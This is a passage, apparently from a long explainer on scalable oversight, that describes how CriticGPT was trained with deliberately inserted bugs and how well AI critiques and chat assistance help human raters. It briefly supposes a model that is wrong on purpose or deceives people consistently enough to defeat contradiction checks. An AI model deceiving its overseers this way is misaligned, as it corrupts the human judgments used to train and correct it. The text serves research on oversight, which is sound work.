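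People could also look for the knowledge inside the model without waiting for it to write a critique. Christiano and colleagues think that people who could see how a system made its predictions might quickly recognize which part represented the diamond, even if they could never have discovered its physics themselves. They do not count this as a solution, because they cannot yet say how people would know they had found the right part, and the system might not represent anything as familiar as a diamond. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) pursues elicitation as a separate approach to scalable oversight, alongside AI assistants and debate. The direction that Phan and colleagues found is a modest example of an internal signal that could reveal an unreported error. But they found it by comparing runs in which they had inserted the mistake themselves, and nobody could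 prepare such a comparison for an attack that relies on physics people do not know.

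## How CriticGPT was trained and what it caught

Unlike the 2022 critic, which only imitated raters, CriticGPT learned through RLHF from raters' comparisons of critiques. Raters had to judge critiques of code whose faults they might not see themselves, so McAleese and colleagues had raters insert faults into the code.

CriticGPT reads a request and an answer, then writes a series of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. In the paper's main example, someone asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer works out the full path of the file and checks how it begins:

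```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

According to CriticGPT's comment, a user could get past this check with a similarly named directory. The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` begins with `/safedir`, so the function would open the file even though it is outside that directory. The comment also mentions symlinks, which are directory entries that can point to files elsewhere. A rater can confirm either problem with a quick test. The comment recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths one directory at a time. This would block the similarly named directory but not the symlink, because `os.path.commonpath` also checks only the text of the path.

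The same critique includes weaker comments, including that the function opens files only for reading and that it prints error details that might be sensitive. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT overstated how serious these issues were. Much of their work went into getting CriticGPT to produce comments like the one about `startswith` without too many like these.

### Inserting bugs and recording them

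The code came from requests and answers in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers chose answers that were at least half Python by line count and kept only the largest block of code from each. In a step the researchers call tampering, a rater then edited the code to add subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a code review.

Suppose ChatGPT has written a function that returns the last ten lines of a file with `lines[-10:]`. A rater could change this to `lines[-10:-1]` and record the bug as "The slice stops before the last line, so the function returns nine lines instead of ten." A reviewer could easily miss the mistake because the altered code still runs and returns almost the right result.

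To keep the bugs from being too easy, raters tested them on an existing critic. The critic produced three critiques of the altered code, and at least one had to miss the bug. If a critic catches a bug with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes this test with probability 1 − p³:

| Chance that one critique catches the bug | Chance that the bug passes the test |
|---|---|
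| 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 48.8% |
| 95% | 14.3% |

The test therefore removes mainly the bugs that a critic finds nearly every time. The critic finds many of the remaining bugs only sometimes, and these should be useful for training because a set of critiques will often include some that mention the bug and some that don't. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and themselves to find. They updated the critic twice while collecting data. Raters tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT.

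The paper's figures for total and average length imply that the training set had about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. That is a smaller majority than the "large majority" described in the text. The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and raters' descriptions of the bugs averaged 126.

### Why a known bug makes ratings more consistent

After inserting the bugs, the same rater compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them. The fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the rater's own bug descriptions. For each critique, the rater answered several questions on a seven-point scale:

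- Did it point out the inserted bug? (Raters answered this separately for each bug.)
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a hallucinated bug?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The researchers asked about these qualities separately because a critique can do well on one and badly on another, which a single score would hide. For example, one critique might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another might make two accurate but trivial complaints.

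Critiques are hard to compare without a recorded bug. Suppose one critique of the function above says it drops the last line, and another says it should have a more descriptive name. A rater who has not understood the slice may prefer the comment about the name, while a more careful rater prefers the one about the missing line. If both raters have a description of the bug, they only need to check which critique mentions the bug.

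McAleese and colleagues measured this by having two raters compare the same pairs of critiques. When the code was ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT output with no recorded bug, the raters often disagreed about which critique was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it. Of the separate questions, they agreed most on whether the critique had caught the recorded bug.

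Low agreement matters because a reward model has to learn from these comparisons. If two raters each pick the better critique 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. If each is right 85% of the time, they will agree in about 75% of cases, and the reward model will have a much clearer pattern to learn.

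The researchers also trained critics without any tampered code. At the project's computing budget, these critics performed far worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent comparisons produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 did the judging in this experiment instead of human raters, so the evidence is weaker.

Tampering also supplies serious bugs for a critic to learn from, which many ordinary answers lack. An existing collection of bugs would do the same, but its code would look less like ChatGPT's. The gold critique was a less reliable guide to quality, because raters tended to score their own critiques higher than independent raters did. But they sometimes rated a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

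### Training on the rankings

The researchers trained a reward model to predict how raters would rank the critiques overall. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the critic to earn high scores from the reward model. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a model can change in one step.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same saved model in the GPT-4 family. The researchers trained the reward model on all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as their computing budget allowed. During PPO, CriticGPT received only requests for critiques. It also had less training than the ChatGPT in public use, which could put it at a disadvantage in a comparison, so the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of computation to CriticGPT. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT made fewer false claims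 and missed fewer problems than this version.

The result against the public ChatGPT was less clear. PPO had made CriticGPT cautious, so it made fewer unfounded claims, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers wanted a way to get longer critiques without training another model.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), makes the critic keep looking for problems and uses the reward model to choose among the results. It works like this:

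1. The researchers insert the marker that begins a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. They generate four different critiques this way.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the signal that ends each of these critiques, along with any closing paragraph that does not comment on a quotation. It then adds another quotation marker and generates four continuations of each.
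4. The search again keeps the best two and repeats the process, for four rounds in total.
5. The researchers choose one critique from all those generated, including the shorter ones from earlier rounds.

The first round produces four candidates. Each of the other three rounds produces four continuations of two critiques, or eight candidates. The total is

4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28.

The search picks the candidate with the highest value of

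reward score + λ × number of highlighted passages,

where λ is a bonus for each passage the critic comments on. A higher λ favors longer critiques.

To see what the bonus does, consider a function that splits a restaurant bill:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = round(total / people, 2)
    return [share] * people
```

It has two bugs. Splitting $10 among three people gives shares of $3.33, which add up to $9.99, and the function crashes if `people` is zero. Suppose the search has produced three critiques. Critique A mentions only the missing cent. Critique B also mentions the crash. Critique C adds a nitpick, that the function has no documentation, and a hallucinated bug, that changing one share will change all the others. (The hallucinated bug resembles the real one in the earlier function that made empty lists. Here the entries are numbers, so replacing one leaves the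 others alone.)

The reward scores below are invented. The last three columns show each critique's total for different values of λ.

| Critique | Passages | Reward score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one real bug | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| B: two real bugs | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| C: two real bugs, a nitpick and a hallucinated bug | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

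With no bonus, the search selects A, and the rater gets no warning about the crash. With a bonus of 0.25, it selects B. With a bonus of 0.5, it selects C, and the rater has to recognize that one of the comments is false. The bonus is the same for real and invented bugs, so the search relies on the reward model's score to exclude false claims.

McAleese and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in practice. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. They tried four values of the bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages. Most of their results for CriticGPT use the version that averaged four.

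The search, using the reward model trained for CriticGPT, also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they still contained more spurious claims than CriticGPT's did at their most precise. The improvement therefore did not come from the search alone.

With FSBS, a developer can change the bonus without retraining the critic. The researchers did not know which setting would produce ratings that train the best models. Testing this would have required collecting a separate set of assisted ratings for each setting and training a model on each set, which was too expensive.

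### Results on inserted bugs

To compare critics, raters saw four critiques of the same code and the description of the recorded bug. They didn't know who or what had written each critique. Unlike in training, nobody rated their own critique.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than ChatGPT, which caught many more than the human reviewers. ChatGPT had no special training to write critiques, which means much of the models' advantage over people came from GPT-4's general ability. The human reviewers were a representative sample of OpenAI's experienced raters, and McAleese and colleagues note that some programmers could surely outperform both models.

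The researchers then compared the benefit of critique training with that of building a larger model. They trained critics of different sizes, using PPO but not the search, and measured how often these critics and ChatGPT models of the same sizes missed inserted bugs. Larger models of both kinds missed fewer bugs, but the trained critics missed fewer than ChatGPT at every size. Extending the trend suggested that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the PPO version of CriticGPT. Pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is usually by far the most expensive.

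That estimate relies on the trend continuing well beyond the largest model tested, and McAleese and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. CriticGPT also had an advantage on the test because it had trained on thousands of bugs inserted in the same way. Compared with ChatGPT, the PPO version did relatively better on inserted bugs than on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave many types of error out of its critiques if they were rare among the inserted bugs. Training a critic on known bugs makes the ratings more consistent, but it also teaches the critic to look for the kinds of bugs people choose to insert.

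### Results on naturally occurring bugs

For a more realistic test, the researchers used bugs that ChatGPT had made without anyone's help. These came from answers that a rater had scored poorly in ordinary work while pointing out a clear problem. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques, but by a smaller margin:

| Comparison | Preference rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
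| CriticGPT over a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |
| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |

The paper reports 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error in each direction. The wider intervals in the last column are estimates based on them. Even these stay above 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. Ties count as half a win for each side.

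The smaller margin over people is partly due to how the researchers collected the bugs. People had already caught every bug in this test, and these bugs are easier for people to find than the inserted ones. The set excludes the errors that raters miss, which are the ones they most need help finding. The inserted bugs are artificial, so neither test measures how well critics find the subtle mistakes that models make in ordinary use.

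The 60.4% figure has caused some confusion. The first paragraph of OpenAI's announcement says that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", and a later passage explains that a second rater preferred the assisted person's critique in more than 60% of comparisons. heise online's *CriticGPT* turned this into people performing "60 percent better". The Decoder's *CriticGPT* reported that people could assess code better in 60% of cases.

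But the 60% measures a preference between two written critiques and doesn't directly measure the accuracy of verdicts. Suppose two people review the `split_bill` function and both mark it as incorrect because of the missing cent, but the one using CriticGPT also mentions the crash. Another rater will probably prefer that critique, which counts as a win for the assisted reviewer even though both reached the same verdict. McAleese and colleagues themselves warn that preference rates also depend partly on style and can overstate a critic's performance. A separate test on competition programs did measure verdicts, and critiques did not significantly help raters.

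### What raters added to the critic's work

Assisted raters started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often kept or deleted comments but less often edited them or wrote new ones. In the 2022 experiment with summaries, raters also mostly chose from the model's comments and did little rewriting.

Raters assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than raters working alone, on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The main benefit of adding a person was fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT produced alone. Raters working without CriticGPT made the fewest false claims but missed the most bugs.

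A developer could also reduce the number of false claims by lowering the FSBS bonus, but then the critic would point out fewer real problems. Assisted raters made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any setting the researchers tried, at a similar level of comprehensiveness. Checking comments and deleting the bad ones evidently removes false claims more selectively than lowering the bonus does.

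Adding a person did not clearly make CriticGPT's critiques better overall, though. Compared with critiques by unassisted people, raters preferred CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time and those by people assisted by CriticGPT 60.4% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The main reason to keep a person involved is therefore to remove false claims, which matters a great deal if the critiques go on to influence training data.

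Raters still accepted some of those claims. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. Critiques by assisted raters contained more hallucinated bugs than critiques by raters who worked alone, so the critic must have led some raters to accept claims they would not have made themselves.

### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on existing ChatGPT training data. They took a large set of answers that a rater had called "flawless" and generated one critique of each, using the version of CriticGPT without the search. Most of the answers did not involve code, so they differed from the critic's training data. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique as a reference. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered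 the answer's rating.

The critic found hundreds of such problems, which is impressive for a model trained mainly on code and useful for anyone who wants to clean up training data. Of the answers it flagged, 24% contained errors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) misread this figure and reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" datasets. If the critic flagged 300 out of 1,000 answers, for example, 72 would contain errors, or 7.2% of the whole set. The paper does not report what share the critic flagged, so readers cannot calculate the real proportion from it.

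The paper compares the 24% with the 6% of answers that a second rater marked down in a separate test without critiques. The two percentages differ in more than whether raters saw a critique, so they don't show that the critic is four times as effective as another person. The 24% is a rate for answers the critic had picked out, while the paper describes the 6% as a rate for "flawless" answers in general and mentions no such selection.

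The example of 1,000 answers shows why this matters. If a second rater marked down 6% without help, that would be 60 answers. There are at least two ways those 60 could be distributed:

| | Marked down without a critique, among the 300 flagged | Marked down with a critique, among the same 300 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters mark down answers at random with respect to the flags | 18 (6%) | 72 (24%) | 18 points |
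| Unaided raters mark down mostly answers that the critic flagged | 50 (17%) | 72 (24%) | 7 points |

In the bottom row, the critic is good at picking out answers that deserve a second look, but its comments change few verdicts. In the row above, the comments matter much more. The published figures are consistent with both. To distinguish them, the researchers would have needed people to rate the flagged answers again without the critiques.

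The audit also had no list of known flaws. A reviewer might have lowered a rating because the critique pointed out a real mistake, or because it described an invented one convincingly. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the reviewer did not think the critic had found anything that substantially lowered the rating. Many of those comments may have been true but minor.

The researchers found that they could use human time better by first reviewing the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, which raised the chance of finding a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinated problems. A developer who can't afford to review every flagged answer could therefore start with these.

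### False alarms, short programs and artificial bugs

McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT's absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was "still quite high". In one example, CriticGPT reviews a program that encrypts messages. It correctly warns that the program discards an authentication tag, a short code the recipient needs to check whether someone has altered the message. It also claims that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong name and risks confusion with an older, insecure library. The researchers note that at least one of the critique's comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. To judge the claim about the name, a rater would need to know how two similarly named Python libraries are related, and checking the claim could take longer than finding some real bugs.

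The programs in the study were also short, averaging about 400 tokens, so most would fit on a page or two. The critic never had to work with several files or navigate a larger project. The researchers did not investigate bugs that arise from many lines working together, which are hard to attach to a single quoted passage. They also tested only one round of critique, so raters could not ask the critic to explain or defend a claim.

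Another limit is that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own. Later research on bug-fixing agents suggests that this difference can be large. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in two ways. They told it to break a program on purpose, and they separately asked it to add a new feature and recorded the cases where this accidentally broke something else.

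Most of the deliberate bugs fell into two categories, errors in keeping track of a program's state and errors in copying or modifying data. The accidental bugs were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that in real software. They were also harder for two of the three models tested:

| Model | Deliberate bugs fixed | Accidental bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
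| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs also differed from real ones. They involved changes to an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs and 1.2 for a standard collection of real ones. The study is only indirect evidence about CriticGPT, because it used bugs inserted by a model rather than by people and tested fixing bugs rather than finding them. Still, it weakens the assumption that a critic good at finding deliberate bugs will be equally good at finding accidental ones.

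*RTLReviewBench* (2026) similarly found that, when AI reviewers were tested on chip-design code, artificial bugs concealed how often they missed real ones. It recommends using real defects where possible, but these can be hard to get. *Tricky$^2$* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and AI errors, used GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to insert the AI errors. It describes collecting natural ones at scale as infeasible, partly because there is often no record of which code a model wrote.

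McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do the tampering, in the hope that the resulting bugs would look more like a model's own mistakes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a version of this idea in which one agent inserts bugs and another tries to fix them. The first agent's reward depends partly on how difficult the bugs are, with a penalty if the second agent fixes them almost always or almost never. The researchers also turn failed repairs into new bugs, which more closely resemble the mistakes developers make while trying to write working code. The method is meant to train better bug-fixing agents, so the results do not show whether it would also produce a better critic. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to math critiques by having a model insert errors into a solution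 and then critique the altered version.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an article about a newer code reviewer, that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had helped develop CriticGPT and had proposed Force Sampling Beam Search.

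## Whether critiques make human verdicts more accurate

Most results for CriticGPT and the 2022 critic are about how many flaws people find. But RLHF trains on human verdicts, and the fourth premise is that critiques make those verdicts more accurate. A rater can find more flaws and still reach a worse verdict, especially when the extra flaws are real but unimportant.

Suppose a rater has to choose the better of two Python functions that check for leap years:

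```python
def is_leap(year):              # function A
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0

def is_leap(year):              # function B
    """Return True if year is a leap year."""
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Critiques can mislead a rater even when every comment is true. Say a rater is choosing between two functions that check for leap years. Function A is correct, but function B gets 1900 wrong, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. A critic points out that A has no documentation, could be a single line and accepts fractional years such as 2024.5. Its only criticism of B is that it also accepts fractional years. If the rater starts each function at 7 points and takes off one per criticism, A gets 4 and B gets 6. Even if the critic also points out the error about 1900, B still scores higher, by 5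 to 4. The rater then knows about every flaw but still chooses the wrong function, because missing documentation and a wrong answer each take off one point.

Something similar happened with the summaries of Yafa's story that Saunders and colleagues published, where the false one replaced her father with her mother. Four different raters scored the two summaries out of 7:

| | Correct summary | False summary |
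|---|---|---|
| Rater without critiques | 6 | 5 |
| Rater with critiques | 5 | 7 |

Both raters of the correct summary noticed that it left out Yafa's search for her father's gloves. The unassisted rater called this omission minor, while the assisted rater accepted a critique about it and called it "medium". Both raters of the false summary noticed its error. The assisted raters found the same flaws as the unassisted raters, but their scores ranked the false summary above the correct one. This is a single sample, and the 7 was probably a slip, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show why counting the flaws that raters find is no substitute for checking their verdict.

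Lower ratings don't show that verdicts improved either. Critiques reduced the average rating of the model's summaries in that experiment by 0.7 points. If they had lowered every rating equally, the order of the summaries would not have changed, and a reward model trained on comparisons would have learned nothing new. Critiques help only if they lower the ratings of worse answers more than those of better ones.

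### Two tests that scored the verdict

Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques made verdicts more accurate. Raters compared answers with and without critiques, and the researchers treated the judgments of five unassisted people as the correct verdict. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model brought small improvements that could have been due to chance. The paper doesn't give the size of either effect. Raters did make comparisons faster with assistance, which would be useful even if accuracy stayed the same. The researchers later switched to counting the flaws raters listed, because that test needed far less work and far fewer ratings to show an effect.

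The result for human-written critiques is encouraging because it shows that a good enough critique can improve a verdict. The model's critiques were helpful less often than people's, so their weaker effect on verdicts is not surprising.

The researchers' definition of the correct verdict also made improvements hard to detect. Suppose each unassisted person picks the better answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of five will then be right about 84% of the time. A perfect rater would agree with that majority in only about 84% of cases and be marked wrong in the rest. If critiques raised a rater's real accuracy from 70% to 75%, the measured accuracy would rise by only about 3.4 points. The problem is worse if unassisted people tend to miss the same flaws. An assisted rater who notices one of these flaws and changes their verdict will be marked wrong, even though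 catching such flaws is the main reason for having a critic.

Code offers a better standard because a program either passes its tests or fails them. McAleese and colleagues used difficult competition problems, similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests dataset. For each problem they collected one ChatGPT solution that passed all the tests and one that failed. Raters from the same pool as in the CriticGPT experiments had 20 minutes to decide which solution had passed, without running the code. Some also saw one critique of each solution, written by an early critic model about the size of GPT-4.

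Raters were slightly more accurate with critiques, but the difference could have been due to chance. Raters became much less accurate as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The researchers suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so they had to generate many solutions to find one that passed. The critic had only one attempt at each solution, did not use Force Sampling Beam Search, and usually failed to spot the bug. Suppose unassisted raters choose correctly 60% of the time, and a single critique has a 5% chance of exposing the bug. If raters always choose correctly when the bug is exposed, accuracy rises to

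0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 100% = 62%.

The researchers would have needed about 9,300 judgments with critiques and as many without to detect a difference this small reliably. With 50 independent attempts, the critic would expose the bug about 92% of the time, but a person or a program would then have to pick the one good critique out of dozens of bad ones. The researchers did not study the effect of giving the critic much more computing power.

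The ban on running code also removed one of the main advantages of a critique. If a critique gives an input that makes a program fail, a rater can normally confirm the failure in seconds. Without running the code, the rater has to trace the program by hand, which may take most of the 20 minutes. The negative result therefore applies to an early critic under difficult conditions. But it comes from the only experiment in the CriticGPT paper that directly measured whether raters reached the right verdict, and the paper's main results depend on the assumption that catching more bugs leads to better labels.

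### The early success with a chat assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports a more positive result from a different kind of help, which was letting people question a language model in a chat before they answered multiple-choice questions. In this method, called sandwiching, the model knows more about a subject than the participants but less than the experts who supply the correct answers. The questions came from MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. On both, people with the model did better than people alone and better than the model alone.

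Participants reported asking the model for specific facts and cross-examining it, which suggested that they had learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that on MMLU, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication. They suggest that many people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

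This strategy can work very well. Suppose a person knows the subject of 40% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, but can only guess among four options on the others. Alone, they score 53%. A model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question scores 70%. Together they score

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%,

which beats both, although the person has not evaluated a single one of the model's arguments. The advantage comes entirely from knowledge that the model lacks, and it shrinks as models learn more.

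The reanalysis has limits too, because people probably asked more questions when a problem was difficult, which would make long conversations look harmful even if they helped. The explanation also fits MMLU better than QuALITY, where people and models may have had complementary reading skills. Bowman and colleagues' result is good evidence that a person and a model can do better together, but weaker evidence that the person can judge what the model tells them.

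### Trusting the model too much or too little

Recchia and colleagues then ran a new experiment designed to make prior knowledge less useful. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and how likely they thought it was to be right. They then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically spending about seven minutes on each question, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

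Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. But the model alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by simply copying its answers. The published figures make it possible to estimate where they lost ground:

| Model's direct answer | Share of questions | People's final accuracy | Difference from copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | About 82% | About −13 points |
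| Wrong | 25% | 37.5% | About +9 points |

On most of the questions the model got wrong, people ended up with its answer, which researchers call over-reliance. But they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers, which is under-reliance. They lost about 13 points by rejecting correct answers, more than the 9 or so they gained by correcting wrong ones, so they scored lower than the model.

This arithmetic applies to any form of AI advice that implies a verdict. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of its correct answers that people keep, and b the share of its wrong answers that they correct. People improve on the model only if

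(1 − p) × b > p × (1 − a).

If a model is right 75% of the time and people wrongly reject 5% of its correct answers, they need to fix more than 15% of its errors to be more accurate than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same people need to fix more than 95% of its errors. A developer may still want a person's judgment even if it lowers average accuracy, because a model that is usually right could be wrong on purpose when it matters. But an experiment that compares assisted people only with unassisted people won't show whether the assisted people are less accurate than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any method of assistance with simply accepting the model's answers.

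Participants were somewhat critical of the model's answers. A person who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would typically move to about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, combined facts from several questions to work out the answer, or both. The rest were mostly slips or lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

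Other kinds of AI help have produced similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to lower performance when the AI system was better alone and improve it when the person was. In the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, the reviewers found no clear overall effect.

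Several biases can cause over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. Anchoring means starting from a number or opinion one has seen and adjusting it too little. For example, if a critic marks a flaw as "critical", a rater who thinks it is trivial may settle on "medium".

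A critique may reduce raters' over-reliance on an answer by giving them reasons to doubt it, but they can rely too much on the critic instead. They may accept an invented bug, or assume that anything the critic leaves out is fine. Raters may also rely on the critic too little if most of its comments are nitpicks, because after dismissing several they may skim past one that describes a real bug.

Relying too much on a shared critic is particularly harmful because it makes raters' mistakes more alike. If three people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if all three believe the same false critique, the vote cannot correct their mistake. McAleese and colleagues note that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF less effective. A reward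 model can average out random mistakes, but it will learn consistent ones as if they were what people want.

### Showing both sides

One possible remedy is to make people consider the case against the model's answer. In the experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants two arguments before the chat, one for each possible answer. The argument for the other answer is much like a critique, except that a model writes it even when the first answer is right.

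People who saw both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant in the planned test. Those who saw both arguments were less swayed by the model's answer and more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, so it needs repeating, but it matches a result from debate experiments with weaker language models as judges. The judges in those experiments also did worse when the stronger model was right, whereas Recchia and colleagues found no such drop among people.

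People who saw both arguments were less well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched less closely with how often they were right. Deferring to a model that is right three times out of four produces reasonably good probabilities, and the arguments made people doubt its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Showing both arguments could still be worthwhile if the model is wrong more often, or if its errors do more harm than unnecessary doubt.

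### Judging first

Another remedy is to have raters judge for themselves before they see any AI output, so that it cannot anchor their first impression. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did this and still often ended up with the model's wrong answers. But because everyone judged first, the results can't show whether people would have deferred even more if they had seen the AI output first. The participants also knew little about the subjects, so their first answers were barely better than guesses. Someone who has just read a short summary or tested a program has a better reason to keep their first opinion.

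CriticGPT's assisted raters started with forms that already contained the critic's comments. This saves effort but gives the critic the greatest influence on where people look. Having raters judge first and see the comments afterward would lose much of that saving, because they would have to review the answer properly without help. It may therefore suit checks on a sample of ratings better than routine work. In such a check, a developer could compare raters' verdicts before and after they see the critiques, and measure how often the critiques lead them to change a right verdict to a wrong one.

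### Showing evidence instead of conclusions

Assistance can also help people check an answer without telling them what to conclude. In their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and other evidence led to more appropriate trust. The study also found that people and AI could do better together than either did alone if the AI's confidence determined whose rating to use, a method that requires no critique. This fits their finding that people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest.

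The 2022 experiment with summaries gives only modest support for adding evidence to critiques. When Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotations, raters worked slightly faster but did not find more flaws. The researchers did not report whether the quotations helped raters reject false critiques, which is where evidence might help most.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a second, more demanding experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. For every question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave another probability, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving their final answer. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its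 answer. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, one point was to look up the exact meaning of each of the two candidate words.

The list did not help:

| Participants | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 106 | 73% | 74% |
| First 67 | 72% | 74% |
| Last 39, with a bonus for correct answers | 75% | 74% |

The list made the first 67 participants do worse, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The last 39 earned $15 for each correct answer and had slightly different instructions. Either change, or chance, might explain why the disadvantage disappeared. Overall, people with the list were less confident in GPT-4's correct answers than people without it, but just as easily convinced by its wrong ones.

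One likely reason is that many of the suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and following the rest took time that people could have spent on their own ideas. A separate group of ten people with web access but no AI help also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. With so few people, this mainly shows that individual ability varies a great deal.

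More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Most of the claims in a wrong answer can be true. Suppose a model gives legal advice that names a real statute and summarizes it correctly, but overlooks an exception that reverses the outcome. Someone who looks up the statute will find the summary accurate and trust the advice more. Recchia and colleagues think people may have become more confident in a conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

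Unlike a general list of things to research, a critique that names the exception would tell the reader exactly where the advice fails. The experiment therefore leaves open whether specific critiques would work better. But it shows that even with time, money and web access, people sometimes fail to notice that a plausible answer is wrong.

### AI-written reviews of research papers

The experiments on verdicts mostly used models from 2022 and 2023, which were much weaker than today's. AI-written reviews of scientific papers provide newer evidence on a task where experts often disagree. A review is a long critique, and the decision to accept or reject the paper is the verdict.

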